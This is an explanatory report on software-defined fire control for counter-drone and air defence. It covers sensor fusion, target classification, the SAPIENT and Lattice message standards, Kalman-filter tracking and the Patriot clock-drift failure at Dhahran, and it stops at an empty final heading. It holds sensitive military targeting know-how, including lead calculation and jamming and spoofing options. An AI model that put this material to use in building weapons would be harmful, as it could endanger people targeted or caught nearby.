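# Software-defined fire control: how sensor fusion, object classification and target handover shape decisions to use force

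## From detection to shot: what a fire-control system does

Fire control is the use of sensor data to aim and fire a weapon at a particular target. Gunners once did it with optical sights and mechanical calculators. In modern counter-drone and air-defence systems, computers do most of this work. They combine data from radars, cameras and radio receivers, estimate what each object is and where it is, and help to point or launch a weapon. Engineers call such a system software-defined when they can change its sensors, weapons and behaviour by altering code rather than hardware.

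Fire control, narrowly defined, means aiming a weapon at a moving target. The term is also used more broadly for the whole process, from first detecting an object to checking after the shot that it is no longer a threat. Aiming is the older problem and the easier one to state exactly.

### Aiming at a moving target

According to *Naval Ordnance and Gunnery*, a US Navy textbook, a stationary target at short range is fairly easy to hit. A distant, moving target is harder because the projectile takes time to arrive, and during that time gravity pulls it down and the target moves. The first three of the textbook's five steps are to measure the target's current position, compute how far ahead of it to aim (the lead angle), and correct for the motion of the ship or vehicle carrying the gun.

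The lead follows from a single condition. Let the target be at position p relative to the gun and move with steady velocity v, and let the projectile travel at an average speed s. The two meet after a time t when the target's distance from the gun equals the distance that the projectile has flown:

|p + vt| = st

A bullet that averages 800 m/s takes about one second to reach a drone 800 m away. If the drone is crossing the line of fire at 30 m/s, it moves 30 m in that time, so the gun must point about two degrees ahead of it. The gun must also point slightly high, because the bullet drops nearly 5 m. If the estimate of the drone's speed is off by 10%, the bullet passes 3 m wide, which is several times the width of a small quadcopter. Good aim therefore depends on a good estimate of the target's motion, and even with a perfect estimate, the shot misses if the drone turns during the bullet's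 flight.

Soldiers without a fire-control computer make up for poor aiming estimates by firing many rounds. The U.S. Army's *Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (C-UAS)* (2023), a manual for brigades and smaller units, teaches them to aim half a football field ahead of a small crossing drone and to fire together at that point. Because each soldier pictures the distance slightly differently, the bullets spread through the air the drone is about to enter.

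Software can replace some of that volume with precision. *Armaments Center's new automated fire control proves ability to defeat drones* (Barth, 2026) describes a US Army project called Simultaneous Weapon Autonomy Technology for Fire Control (SWAT-FC). Its developers put new aiming software on the Common Remotely Operated Weapon Station (CROWS), a gun mount that a soldier controls from a distance. They adapted Gunslinger, fire-control code the Army had written for a reconnaissance aircraft, to shoot from the ground into the air. The software combines Gunslinger's calculations with data from the vehicle's own sensors to keep the gun on the drone while the vehicle drives. In April 2026, the team tested it at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland and destroyed drones while shooting on the move.

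The Army expects the mature software to reduce the number of rounds needed per drone. The project also uses a modular design with common interfaces so that other Army programmes can reuse the code. The April trial shows that the method works under some conditions, but there is not yet evidence of how often. Barth, who writes for the arsenal that developed the system, gives no hit rate, range or count of rounds. The team still plans to raise the speed of both the vehicle and the drones in later tests.

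A related Army system, BLADE, pairs the same kind of gun with a precision radar. Its software continually recalculates an intercept point and aims the gun there (Barth, 2026, *Kinetic C-UAS Industry Day gathers armament experts for networking, tech updates*). The computer solves the equation above for t again each time the radar supplies a new position and velocity.

Machines have done this calculation for about a century. Warships carried mechanical rangekeepers for use against other ships, and between the world wars aircraft posed the same problem at higher speed and in three dimensions. According to *Detection, Observation, and Fire Control Systems*, armies and navies responded with anti-aircraft directors. These were analogue computers that tracked an aircraft by telescope, and later by radar, then calculated the lead and steered the guns. Aircraft kept getting faster, and *Naval Ordnance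 and Gunnery* records that designers in the Second World War had to cut the time these machines took to reach a solution, above all for machine guns, whose short range left few seconds to use it. From the 1960s, digital computers took over this work on warships. They also linked the guns to missiles and to the ship's other sensors, which brought search, tracking and the choice of weapon into the same system as aiming.

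### The stages of an engagement

An American naval textbook, available online as the Federation of American Scientists' *Introduction*, illustrates the whole chain with an invented incident. A cruiser is on alert off a hostile coast when a receiver picks up a radar signal from the direction of the shore. This is a detection, a single sensor report that something may be at a given place or bearing at a given moment. The receiver supplies only a bearing. The ship's search radar then adds distance, and a second radar adds height. The computer uses repeated measurements to build a track, its running estimate of one object's position and motion.

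Next the crew must work out what the object is. The receiver's software compares the signal with a library of known radars and matches it to the radar of an attack aircraft that can carry anti-ship missiles. That match settles the classification, or what kind of thing the object is. It also largely settles the identification, or whose it is, because only the hostile country flies that aircraft in the story. When the aircraft's radar switches from searching to following a single target, the officer on watch concludes under the rules of engagement that an attack is imminent and chooses a surface-to-air missile. Choosing which weapon to use against which target, and when, is called weapon assignment.

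In the engagement step, the computer calculates an intercept point within the missile's reach, the officer authorises the launch, and the ship's sensors follow both missile and aircraft until they meet. In the last step, assessment, the radar shows the target falling into the sea, and its signal stops. If the missile had missed, the crew would still have had a track and could have fired again.

In this incident, a single receiver gave the crew the first warning, the type of aircraft, the sign of an imminent launch and part of the proof that the missile had worked. It would have provided none of this if the aircraft had not been transmitting.

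Organisations divide the chain differently. The Department of Homeland Security's *Counter-UAS Selection Considerations* (2025), a set of slides from the department's test laboratory, has four stages: detect, track or locate, classify or identify, and mitigate. (UAS stands for unmanned aircraft system, a drone together with its controls.) *Military publishes handbook on how to identify, react to, and hide* (Nieberg, 2026) describes a Pentagon guide that also has four stages, but ends with a report up the chain of command. The U.S. Army manual includes a separate "decide" stage, which covers whether to engage at all and by what means. The difference matters for automation because a chain without a decision stage can make the move from identifying a drone to stopping it look like another data-processing step.

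### What each sensor measures and misses

Radar measures distance by transmitting radio waves and timing the echo. An echo from an object 3 km away returns after 20 millionths of a second. The antenna gives the direction, and a shift in the echo's frequency shows how fast the object is approaching or receding. Radar works in the dark and in most weather, but drones are hard to detect because they reflect so little. The strength of an echo falls with the fourth power of distance, so an object with a sixteenth of the reflecting area can be detected only half as far away. Echoes from the ground can also hide a low-flying drone, and radar struggles to tell a hovering drone from a stationary object, according to *Intelligent Multimodal Multi-Sensor Fusion-Based UAV Identification, Localization, and Countermeasures* (Tao, Gao and colleagues, 2025).

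Visible-light and thermal cameras measure direction very precisely and show an object's shape, so an operator can recognise a quadcopter or a bird. However, a single camera does not measure distance, and it needs a clear line of sight. Fog and poor light degrade the image. A camera zoomed in far enough to show a distant drone covers only a small patch of sky, so it usually needs a cue, a message from another sensor giving the direction to point in.

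Radio receivers pick up the signals that pass between a drone and its operator. One receiver may find only the drone's bearing, while several can fix its position and sometimes the operator's as well. Software can often identify the model by matching the signal to a library. The Department of Homeland Security found that background noise in a stadium typically rises by 10 decibels during a large event, and that this probably cuts a receiver's range to about 30 per cent of normal. A rise of 10 decibels is a tenfold increase in noise power, and because a one-way signal weakens with the square of distance, the range shrinks by the square root of ten, or a little over three times.

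A more basic limit is that a radio receiver cannot find a drone that does not transmit. *EchoHawk* (2026), a paper on acoustic detection, makes this point about autonomous drones, which can fly a route without a control link. Other drones have a link that the receiver may not detect or recognise. The Department of Defense's *Counter-UAS Operations* guide notes that control through mobile-phone networks and optical fibre is becoming more common, and a radio receiver can detect almost nothing from a signal inside a fibre.

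Microphones pick up the regular tones of a drone's motors and propellers, even when the drone isn't transmitting. The microphones are cheap and emit nothing that would reveal them, but their range is short, and wind and traffic drown out the sound. Sound from a drone 500 m away also takes about a second and a half to arrive, and by then a drone flying at 50 m/s has moved more than 70 m from the position the microphones indicate.

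In tests, the Department of Homeland Security measured how long sensors took to locate a drone once they had a line of sight to it. One short-range radar took a median of 31 seconds and another took 122 seconds. A radio sensor tested alongside the slower radar had a median of 3 seconds but a mean of 69, because it usually found the drone almost at once but occasionally took a very long time. The sensors also lost drones they had found. With a line of sight, the faster radar located the drone 54 per cent of the time, the radio sensor 37 per cent and the slower radar about 6 per cent. These results cover three devices on particular test ranges, and other products may do much better or worse.

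Designers therefore combine sensors. *UAS Detection Technical Considerations*, guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, treats radar and radio receivers as the usual primary sensors for initial detection, and cameras and microphones mainly as a way to check what they find. If a drone transmits no radio signals, such a system depends on radar alone for initial detection.

### Ways to stop a drone

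An effector is anything used to stop a target. The U.S. Army sorts effectors into physical and nonphysical methods; Tao and colleagues call these hard kill and soft kill. Physical effectors include guns, missiles, nets, interceptor drones that ram or capture the target, lasers that burn it, and high-power microwaves that disable its electronics. Nonphysical effectors act on signals. A jammer blocks the target drone's control link or satellite navigation, a spoofer gives it a false position, and a takeover system imitates the operator's controller and may be able to land the drone somewhere safe.

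Countermeasures differ in range and risk. According to the Department of Homeland Security, net guns generally reach no more than 300 m, and broadband jamming can disrupt other people's communications in the same frequency bands. Bullets and debris fall to the ground, and a jammed drone may also crash. The choice of countermeasure also depends on how the drone navigates. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Small Drones, Big Problems*, an account of a 2026 handbook from the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, notes that a drone can sometimes get round jamming by changing frequency or operating autonomously. If a drone has no radio link, radio receivers can't detect it and jammers can't stop it.

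Effectors also differ in how long they take to work. A jamming signal arrives almost instantly, although the operator may have to keep transmitting for some time. A laser has to stay on one spot long enough to do damage. An interceptor drone must launch and fly to the target, which keeps approaching in the meantime.

### The time budget

The time available to engage a drone is the time it takes to fly from where the defenders detect it to where they must stop it. Suppose a drone flies straight in at 50 m/s and the defenders must stop it 500 m out. If they detect it at 5 km, it has 4,500 m to cover, which gives them 90 seconds. Suppose also, for illustration, that confirming the track takes 10 seconds, checking the object by camera takes 15, and the interceptor's flight takes 20. Those steps use 45 seconds and leave 45 for a decision.

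If the defenders detect the same drone at 2 km, they have 30 seconds, which is less time than the steps take even if nobody pauses to deliberate.

| Drone speed | Detection distance | Time available | Needed for other steps | Left for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m/s | 5 km | 90 s | 45 s | 45 s |
| 50 m/s | 2 km | 30 s | 45 s | None (15 s short) |
| 20 m/s | 2 km | 75 s | 45 s | 30 s |

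The break-even distance for the faster drone is 2,750 m, and every second of deliberation adds 50 m to it. The Department of Homeland Security lists 13 radars whose makers claim ranges of about 1 km to about 10 km against small drones, and four of those claims are 2.5 km or less. The comparison is rough because a drone that flies at 50 m/s is usually larger than the drones those claims are based on, and so easier for radar to detect.

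The target's speed matters as much as the detection range. According to Inside Unmanned Systems, the handbook lists small commercial drones at 20 to 45 miles per hour (roughly 9 to 20 m/s) and medium ones, such as the Iranian Shahed-136, at 70 to 140 miles per hour (31 to 63 m/s), so the worked example falls in the medium class. Detecting a small quadcopter at 2 km can still leave half a minute to decide (last row of the table).

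This arithmetic is the main argument for automating fire control, but it supports some kinds of automation better than others. Software can confirm a track and turn a camera faster than a person can, but it cannot make the interceptor fly faster. If software cut those two steps from 25 seconds to 5, the defenders who detected the drone at 2 km would have 5 seconds to decide instead of none. The handbook makes a similar distinction. It treats tracking objects and cueing sensors as routine machine tasks, and makes any wider autonomy depend on the rules of engagement, the risk to civilians and legal accountability.

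Defenders can also gain time without changing how they make the decision. A sensor placed far enough forward to detect the drone at 3,750 m would give them 20 seconds to decide, even if every other step took as long as before. A jammer would save the interceptor's flight time, provided the drone had a link to jam. These remedies help less when many drones arrive together. If ten arrive at once and each needs its own decision, an operator who would have 45 seconds to decide about a single drone has 4.5 seconds for each.

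## What makes fire control software-defined

An operator with 4.5 seconds for each drone has no time to copy a bearing from a radar screen into a camera's controls. The equipment has to exchange that data automatically, and the code that handles the exchange increasingly determines what the system can do. In a software-defined system, the owner can connect a new radar to an existing gun by installing code instead of rebuilding the gun's electronics.

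### Networked, automated and autonomous

Manufacturers often use "software-defined" alongside three other words that describe different properties. A networked system passes data between separate units. Britain's air defences in 1940 were networked, though they had no software and very little automation. Radar stations telephoned their reports to filter rooms, where people combined them by hand.

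An automated system carries out a step that a person would otherwise do. Mechanical rangekeepers on warships automated the lead calculation with gears and cams, so engineers who wanted a different calculation had to make new parts.

An autonomous weapon, in the broadest sense, selects and attacks a target without anyone making that choice at the time. A moored contact mine does this with a simple fuse and needs no network or code.

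The gun mount that the US Army tested at Aberdeen is software-defined because new code adapted it to shoot at drones, but it need not be networked or autonomous. Later updates could make it networked by letting it accept tracks from a neighbouring vehicle, or autonomous by letting it choose targets and fire without a soldier's command, all without changing how the gun looks.

### Separating the weapon from its radar

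The US Army designed its Patriot missile battery around a single radar, and the launchers could fire only at targets that this radar was tracking. If the radar failed or a hill blocked its view of the target, the launchers could not fire, even when another radar nearby had a good track.

The Army's Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS) removes that dependence. Army officials describe it as a single common network for sensors, effectors and command posts, according to DefenseScoop's *Army picks Anduril to provide next-gen fire control platform for IBCS-M program*. Its kits connect existing equipment to the network, so a launcher can use a track from another unit's radar.

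This works only if the equipment shares a message format. In May 2026, companies brought more than 60 counter-drone systems and 40 command-and-control applications to an exercise in the Netherlands, according to the NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA) in *Allies and industry test the latest counter-drone technology during NATO exercise* (2026). Connecting each of 60 systems separately to each of 40 applications would take 2,400 interfaces. With a common format, each product needs only one, or 100 in all.

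### SAPIENT: registration, detection and task

SAPIENT is a British standard for such messages. A Ministry of Defence project has developed it since 2013, and the British Standards Institution (BSI) first issued it as BSI Flex 335 in 2023. *SAPIENT Interface Control Document* (Marshall, Faulkner and Mann, 2023) describes the version just before the first BSI edition. That version has three main parts: nodes, which are sensors or effectors; a decision-making module, which combines the nodes' reports and gives them tasks; and middleware, which carries and stores the messages.

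A node first sends a registration message stating its type and capabilities. (Engineers also use "registration" to mean aligning sensors to a common position, direction and clock.) In the document's example, the message from a steerable camera sets a status report every five seconds, gives a false-alarm rate of one per second and lists "human" as the only class of object the camera can recognise. Other permitted types of node include radars, jammers, missiles and people.

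The camera then sends a detection report. The example contains a time, an identifier for the object, a position 40 m above the camera and two probabilities. The first, 0.99, is the confidence that a real object is there. The second, 1, is the confidence that the object is an "air vehicle", a class that includes both airliners and quadcopters. The standard also has narrower classes that separate manned from unmanned aircraft and commercial from military ones, but the example gives only the top-level class.

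The example also contradicts the camera's registration, which listed only humans. Marshall and colleagues tell developers to keep the two messages consistent, but a correctly formatted report can still break that rule.

In the third step, the decision-making module sends a task message. In the example, the message directs the camera to look at a particular position, and the camera must reply that it accepts or rejects the task. Other tasks can make the camera ignore a region or raise its detection threshold to reduce false alarms. Either change makes the lack of a report weaker evidence that the sky is empty.

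Effectors receive tasks in the same format as sensors, so a jammer or missile might receive "arm", "start" or "stop" where a camera might receive a request for a snapshot. Under the document's design, the module is meant to generate most tasks itself, but an operator can override it where a person needs to control an effector. The task message identifies the node that sent it but has no dedicated field for a person who approved it. A buyer who wants human approval for every shot must therefore build that check into the module or the effector.

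The second BSI edition of the SAPIENT standard appeared in March 2024. It added hierarchies of nodes, moving platforms and lists of classes that users can define while the system is running, according to *New milestone as BSI publishes updated SAPIENT standard* (2024). Users can therefore add a new category of object without waiting for a new edition of the standard.

### Lattice: entities and tasks

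Lattice is a commercial platform from the American defence company Anduril. SAPIENT specifies only messages, whereas Lattice also includes the software that distributes them. Anduril's *Principles* traces the design to the company's surveillance towers, which ran image recognition and sensor fusion on board and sorted suspected threats without an operator. Anduril still advises developers to write programs that keep working when the network fails.

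The basic unit in Lattice is the entity, which can represent a drone, a radio signal or a zone drawn on a map. According to Anduril's *Entities overview*, an entity is a set of components, most of them optional, such as a location or a list of sensors. Other programs decide how to handle an entity by checking which components it has. A producer can publish an incomplete entity because even a partial report may be useful. For example, a radio receiver might create a track with only a signal and a rough area, and later reports could make the track more precise.

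Users and programs can also override some fields on an entity, even one that another program created. In Anduril's example, an operator sets a track's disposition, the field for whether it is friendly or hostile, to hostile. Other computers on the network eventually receive the change, but not all at once, so two operators may briefly have different dispositions for the same track.

Lattice sends out an update when the producer changes an entity's source time, and does not compare all the other fields. If a program corrected an entity's class but left the source time unchanged, other programs might never receive the correction. The service that distributes entities also provides no history, so an investigator would need a separate log to reconstruct what was on an operator's screen before a shot.

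Lattice represents instructions as tasks. Anduril's *Tasks overview* explains that a task can go to a machine, a service, a group or a human. Each task must record the operator or program that created it and the one that last updated it. It starts with the status "sent" and ends as either "done OK" or "done not OK", after which nobody can update it. The agent carrying out the task reports this status. For a visual-identification task given to a camera, "done OK" means that the camera completed the task, not that the object was hostile.

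### How one program's output becomes another's premise

Both data models mix measurements with judgements. The table below lists the fields that matter most as software moves from a sensor report towards a shot.

| Field | Data model | What it contains | What a later program can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Both | Mainly a measurement | Point a camera or gun |
| Class | SAPIENT | A judgement about what the object is | Discard birds and keep drones |
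| Confidence | SAPIENT | An estimate of how likely that judgement is to be right | Accept or reject the report at a threshold |
| Disposition | Lattice | A judgement by an operator or program | Propose the track as a target |
| Task status | Both | A report from whoever received the task | Move on to the next step |

Information about uncertainty can be lost as these judgements pass from one program to the next. Suppose radar software gives a probability of 0.95 that an object is real. A camera program gives 0.9 that the object, if real, is a drone, and a third program gives 0.9 that such a drone is hostile. The probability that a hostile drone is there is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.77. If the third program records only "hostile", the program that proposes targets receives no information about the 0.23 probability that no hostile drone is there.

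SAPIENT's behaviour field creates a similar risk. Marshall and colleagues give the example of an object that is a person with probability 0.6 and an animal with probability 0.3. Any probability in the behaviour field is then conditional on the object being a person. If the field gives 0.9 for "running", the probability of a running person is only 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54.

A missing value can also cause errors. Some radars measure distance and bearing but not height, so they leave the altitude field empty. Under the 2023 document, the receiving program then treats the object as being on the ground. If that program cues a camera, the camera may point well below the drone.

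The fields for velocity and position error are also optional. A valid report can therefore be inadequate for aiming a gun, because calculating the lead requires the target's velocity. The document recommends sub-second timing accuracy for detection reports, but this can also be inadequate for aiming, since an error of half a second puts a drone flying at 50 m/s 25 m from its reported position.

SAPIENT partly remedies this by allowing a combined report to list the individual detections behind it. A later program or an investigator can use that list to trace a judgement back to its sources, but including it is also optional.

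### Three routes into service

SAPIENT reached NATO through repeated trials. Savage (2023) reported in September that NATO planned to adopt it as a formal standardisation agreement, which would need approval from 14 countries. NATO has since opted for a less binding standardisation recommendation, numbered 4869.

British government guidance, *SAPIENT networked autonomous sensing*, still places that adoption in the future, while Defence Online (2026) treats it as complete. The recommendation is already in practical use. After the May 2026 exercise, NCIA certified that command software from the company Airwayz had connected with 31 fusion nodes and 15 edge nodes under it, according to Autonomy Global's *Airwayz Overwatch Leads Team Bravo at NATO TIE26, Receives SAPIENT Interoperability Certificate* (2026). (Fusion nodes combine reports; edge nodes are sensors or effectors.)

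Airwayz adds that only a handful of command systems at the exercise used SAPIENT to command effectors directly. If that is right, the standard is much better established for sharing sensor reports than for controlling weapons. In August 2026, the best-performing command systems went on to a field exercise with troops in Latvia. NCIA (2026) reports that Captain Joe Pisoni, the US Navy officer in charge of the exercise series, called technical interoperability "only the starting point".

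SAPIENT has also been used in at least one live operation. The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), which developed the standard, says Dutch forces used compliant equipment to intercept "numerous unauthorised drones" at the NATO summit in The Hague in June 2025. Its account, *Security breach averted* (2025), does not say how many drones there were or what stopped them. The account is evidence that the equipment worked in the operation, but it does not show how reliably it worked.

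In November 2025, Anduril announced that the US Army had chosen Lattice for IBCS Maneuver, a programme to protect moving troops from drones. The Army had found the existing IBCS hardware too bulky to move and set up easily. DefenseScoop also reports Anduril's claim that it connected an unfamiliar sensor and effector within hours in a trial at Yuma, Arizona. In March 2026, the Pentagon chose Lattice as its common counter-drone platform. US Northern Command, which defends American territory, used it in a counter-drone exercise that September, as Vincent (2026) reports in *What's unique about Northcom's Falcon Peak 26.2 counter-drone exercise*.

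The Army has since expanded its use of Lattice beyond air defence. *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (Lawrence, 2026) describes an October 2026 contract to extend Next Generation Command and Control to more units, starting with I Corps. That programme also runs on Lattice but is separate from IBCS Maneuver.

Volunteers from the drone-reconnaissance group Aerorozvidka began building Ukraine's Delta system to meet front-line needs after the war in the Donbas started in 2014, and the Ministry of Defence later took it over. The government formally adopted it in 2023, and in 2025 the ministry extended it to all levels of the armed forces. Delta combines drone video, satellite images and reports from troops on a shared map. It is mainly for sharing information and planning operations, so it covers the early stages of fire control more fully than the aiming of a weapon.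 Its developers could change it during the war when soldiers asked, whereas changes to SAPIENT go through a standards committee.

### One platform or an open standard

A common platform simplifies training, because soldiers need to learn only one interface. It also makes one company responsible for getting the parts to work together. The British guidance promotes SAPIENT as a way to avoid lock-in, but accepts that buying from a single supplier can bring better performance, assurance and technical support.

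The main objection is that the buyer comes to depend on the vendor. Anduril publishes Lattice's data models, so another company can connect its radar to Lattice. Replacing Lattice would be much harder, because every connected sensor and weapon would need a new service to exchange entities and tasks. Anduril also tells developers to work with one of its representatives to decide which task definitions to use. The Army has brought more companies into Next Generation Command and Control by awarding nine of them $93.6 million to build applications (Ceder, 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*). The applications may compete, but they still depend on the platform underneath. A faulty update to that platform could also affect many units at once.

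The SAPIENT standard makes components easier to replace. Its contributors agreed not to assert patents essential to using the standard, and any company can write a decision-making module. However, the standard does not require manufacturers to reveal how their products work. A buyer can replace a classifier that performs badly but may be unable to find out why it failed.

A government could combine the approaches by buying one platform and requiring it to exchange messages in an open standard. It would then need to check what information is lost when messages are converted. Lattice has a field for disposition, but the 2023 SAPIENT detection report does not. An operator's judgement that a track was friendly might never reach a weapon connected through SAPIENT unless the two sides agreed on another place to put it.

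## Tracks and custody: how software keeps hold of one object

An operator's judgement that a track is friendly protects an aircraft only while the track still refers to that aircraft. Software has to infer whether it does, because no sensor measures this directly. A radar detects where and when something reflected its pulse, but not whether two detections a second apart came from the same object.

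Each sensor report of an object is a detection, and the software builds a track of the object from successive detections. Custody is unbroken, justified confidence that a track still refers to the same physical object. A system can have a track without custody. For example, if the software starts adding a bird's detections to a drone's track, the screen still shows one smooth path with one track number.

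A track is a hypothesis about the world. *State estimation and tracking*, a lecture by Barr, Hiscocks and colleagues (2021) published by the British defence laboratory Dstl, starts from the fact that an object's true state is hidden. Measurements are noisy, and sensors sometimes report objects that do not exist or miss objects that do. To keep a track, the software must assume that a real object is there, that all the detections in the track came from it, and that it moves roughly as expected.

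### One cycle of a tracker

Suppose that after the last radar report, a drone's track puts it 1,020 m away and approaching at 20 m/s. The software begins each cycle by predicting the drone's new position, which one second later is 1,000 m away. The uncertainty grows with this prediction because the speed estimate is inexact and the drone may have accelerated. If the prediction has a variance of 400 m², its standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is 20 m.

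The next step is gating, which discards reports too far from the prediction to be plausible. The radar now reports an object at 1,030 m, with a measurement variance of 100 m². The variances of the prediction and the measurement add up to 500 m², so the report should typically differ from the prediction by about 22 m. A gate of three standard deviations accepts anything within 67 m of the prediction, including this report, which is 30 m away. A narrower gate lets in fewer birds and stray echoes but can lose a drone that turns sharply. Barr and colleagues leave the gate's size and shape to the operator because the right choice depends on the situation.

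The software then associates the report with a track. This is easy when one track has one report in its gate.

To update the track, most systems use some form of the Kalman filter, which takes its name from the engineer Rudolf Kálmán. It averages the prediction and the measurement, giving more weight to whichever is more certain. The weight on the measurement is called the gain:

gain = 400 / (400 + 100) = 0.8

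new estimate = 1,000 + 0.8 × (1,030 − 1,000) = 1,024 m

new variance = (1 − 0.8) × 400 = 80 m²

The new standard deviation is about 9 m, smaller than both the prediction's 20 m and the measurement's 10 m. With a worse radar that had a measurement variance of 1,600 m², the gain would be 0.2 and the estimate would move only to 1,006 m.

A full tracker does the same calculation in two or three dimensions and also estimates velocity, which is needed to calculate the gun's lead. The basic filter assumes that measurements relate linearly to position. Radars measure distance and angle, which do not, so engineers use an approximation (the extended Kalman filter) or represent the possible positions by thousands of sample points (a particle filter).

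Barr and colleagues note that in the basic filter, the new variance does not depend on the measured value. This matters for custody because the software would still calculate a variance of 80 m² if the report at 1,030 m came from a bird. A small variance shows that the estimate is precise if the software has associated the right reports, but it is not evidence that the association is correct.

### A gate in the wrong place

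On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot battery protecting the area did not fire at it. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, traced the failure to the range gate, the area of airspace where the software calculated that the radar should next look for the target.

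After the radar detected an object that resembled a Scud, the software used the object's velocity and the detection time to calculate where it should appear next. The system then processed only that area and treated an object found there as a confirmed Scud. The computer kept time in tenths of a second and lost a little precision when it converted the count for this calculation. The error grew for as long as the system ran.

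| Hours running | Clock error | Shift of the gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 s | 7 m |
| 8 | 0.0275 s | 55 m |
| 20 | 0.0687 s | 137 m |
| 100 | 0.3433 s | 687 m |

According to Army officials, the Patriot could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by half its width or more, which happened after about 20 hours of operation. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

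Israeli data had revealed the drift to the Army two weeks earlier, and the Army released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February it warned users about very long run times without saying how long was too long. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock.

The same clock error would matter much less against a drone. At 50 m/s, an error of a third of a second shifts the gate by only 17 m.

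### When two objects cross

Association becomes difficult when two objects are so close that either could have produced either report. Suppose the software predicts that two objects flying along the same line are at 0 m (object A) and 10 m (object B), and the radar reports objects at 6 m and 20 m. The simplest method, nearest neighbour, gives each track the closest report, so both tracks take the report at 6 m and the software ignores the one at 20 m. Global nearest neighbour compares complete pairings and picks the one with the smallest total distance, so A gets 6 m and B gets 20 m. However, it makes a final choice at every scan, even when two pairings are almost equally likely.

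Probabilistic data association avoids that decision. It calculates how likely each report is to belong to a track and moves the track towards a weighted average. The joint version does this for all tracks at once. Kropfreiter, Meyer and colleagues (2023), in *Track Coalescence and Repulsion in Multitarget Tracking*, show how this averaging can go wrong. If one object is at −1 and another at +1, and each report is equally likely to belong to either, the method places both at 0, where there is no object. The two tracks merge and can take a while to separate after the objects do.

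Multiple-hypothesis tracking keeps several possible histories and chooses between them after more reports arrive. The version Kropfreiter and colleagues tested kept the alternatives for five scans. It typically makes close objects appear too far apart. To explain why, the researchers analyse a simplified case in which software picks the best pairing of reports with objects from a single scan. If two objects are 10 m apart and the measurement error is also 10 m, their formulas imply that the software chooses the wrong pairing 24 per cent of the time and puts the objects about 14 m apart on average. When objects cross paths, their estimated tracks tend to turn away from each other instead of crossing, so each track continues with the wrong object.

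The team tested these methods in 1,000 simulated runs of each of four scenarios. The sensor detected each object only half the time and produced an average of ten false reports per scan over a square 1.5 km wide. As predicted, the standard joint probabilistic filter merged tracks and multiple-hypothesis tracking pushed them apart. When two objects started side by side, the joint probabilistic methods showed only one track until the objects separated, so a defender would have counted one drone instead of two.

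A newer method, belief propagation, largely avoided both errors. It approximates the joint probabilities in a way that favours the likelier pairings, but this makes it overconfident. Overconfidence is a drawback for custody because an operator needs to know when there is doubt about which object is which.

| Method | How it handles close objects | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | Gives each track the closest report | Two tracks take the same report |
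| Global nearest neighbour | Picks the best complete pairing at each scan | Tracks swap objects |
| Joint probabilistic | Averages the reports by probability | Tracks merge |
| Multiple-hypothesis | Keeps several histories and chooses later | Tracks move apart or swap objects |
| Belief propagation | Approximates the probabilities, favouring likely pairings | Overstated confidence |

Computing time also limits the choice of method. In a five-minute scenario, the joint probabilistic filter took a mean of 1.4 seconds to process six objects but 49 minutes to process nine. The median for nine was only 84 seconds, so a minority of extremely slow runs drove up the mean. A defender facing a swarm could not know in advance whether a run would be slow. Belief propagation took 24 seconds for six objects and 31 for nine.

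### Confirming and dropping tracks

A single detection may be a stray echo, so trackers start with a tentative track and confirm it only after more detections. The usual test requires M detections in N scans. *Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cognitive Radar Resource Management* (2026), for example, uses three detections in four scans.

The effect of such a rule is easy to calculate. Suppose a radar detects a real drone in 80 per cent of scans, and a false report falls in the gate of a tentative track in 10 per cent of scans. If each scan is independent, the chances of confirmation within four scans are:

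| Detections required | Real drone confirmed | False track confirmed | Earliest confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 4 | 97% | 5.2% | 2nd scan |
| 3 of 4 | 82% | 0.4% | 3rd scan |
| 4 of 4 | 41% | 0.01% | 4th scan |

If stray echoes start 1,000 tentative tracks, the loosest rule lets about 52 false tracks onto the screen and the middle rule lets through about 4. The strictest rule removes nearly all false tracks but misses most real drones on the first attempt.

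Poor detection makes the delay much longer. Kropfreiter and colleagues got the best results from their joint probabilistic filters by requiring 12 detections in 24 scans. At one scan per second, confirmation takes at least 12 seconds, during which a drone at 50 m/s flies 600 m. Their sensor detected each object in only half of scans on average, so 12 detections would take about 24 seconds, most of the 30 seconds available in the earlier example of a drone detected at 2 km.

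Dense clutter also weakens the test itself. In a simulation on a 20 m line, *A linear algorithm for multi-target tracking in the context of possibility theory* (2018) found that with ten false reports per time step, some were likely to line up by chance and look like a moving object for several steps.

A buyer comparing trackers needs the rates of true and false confirmation as well as the average delay before confirmation. *A Computationally Efficient Likelihood Approximation for Target Tracking in Time-Varying Multipath Channels* (2026) defines all three, but calculates the delay only from runs in which the software confirmed the track. A tracker could therefore have a short average delay if it quickly confirmed the easiest half of drones and never confirmed the rest.

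Software also needs a rule for dropping a track, for example when its uncertainty grows too large or too much time passes without a detection. *Target Tracking via LiDAR-RADAR Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Racing* (2025) describes a tracker for racing cars that needs fewer recent detections to keep a track than to confirm one, so a few misses do not delete a track that was hard to establish. *Multi-Observer Vehicle Localization Case Study with Roadside Radar and Connected Vehicle Sensing* (2026) keeps a road vehicle's track for about five seconds without a detection, to allow for objects that briefly block the view. A drone at 20 m/s flies 100 m in that time. If the software keeps the track that long, it may give the drone its old number when it reappears, but it may also give that number to a different object.

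### How custody decays

While an object is out of sight, the software can only predict. Suppose the last estimate had a position error of 10 m and a speed error of 3 m/s, both standard deviations. After ten seconds the speed error alone contributes 30 m. If the two errors are independent, their squares add:

√(10² + 30²) ≈ 32 m

If the error grows equally in both horizontal directions, the gate now covers ten times the area, and about ten times as many stray reports fall inside it.

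The 32 m figure also depends on the object keeping its course and speed. A drone flying at 20 m/s should be 200 m further on after ten seconds. If it turned 90 degrees as soon as it disappeared, it is 283 m from the predicted position, or 400 m if it turned back. A tracker can allow for turns by increasing the uncertainty faster, but its gate soon covers everywhere the drone could have reached.

### Measuring custody on small drones

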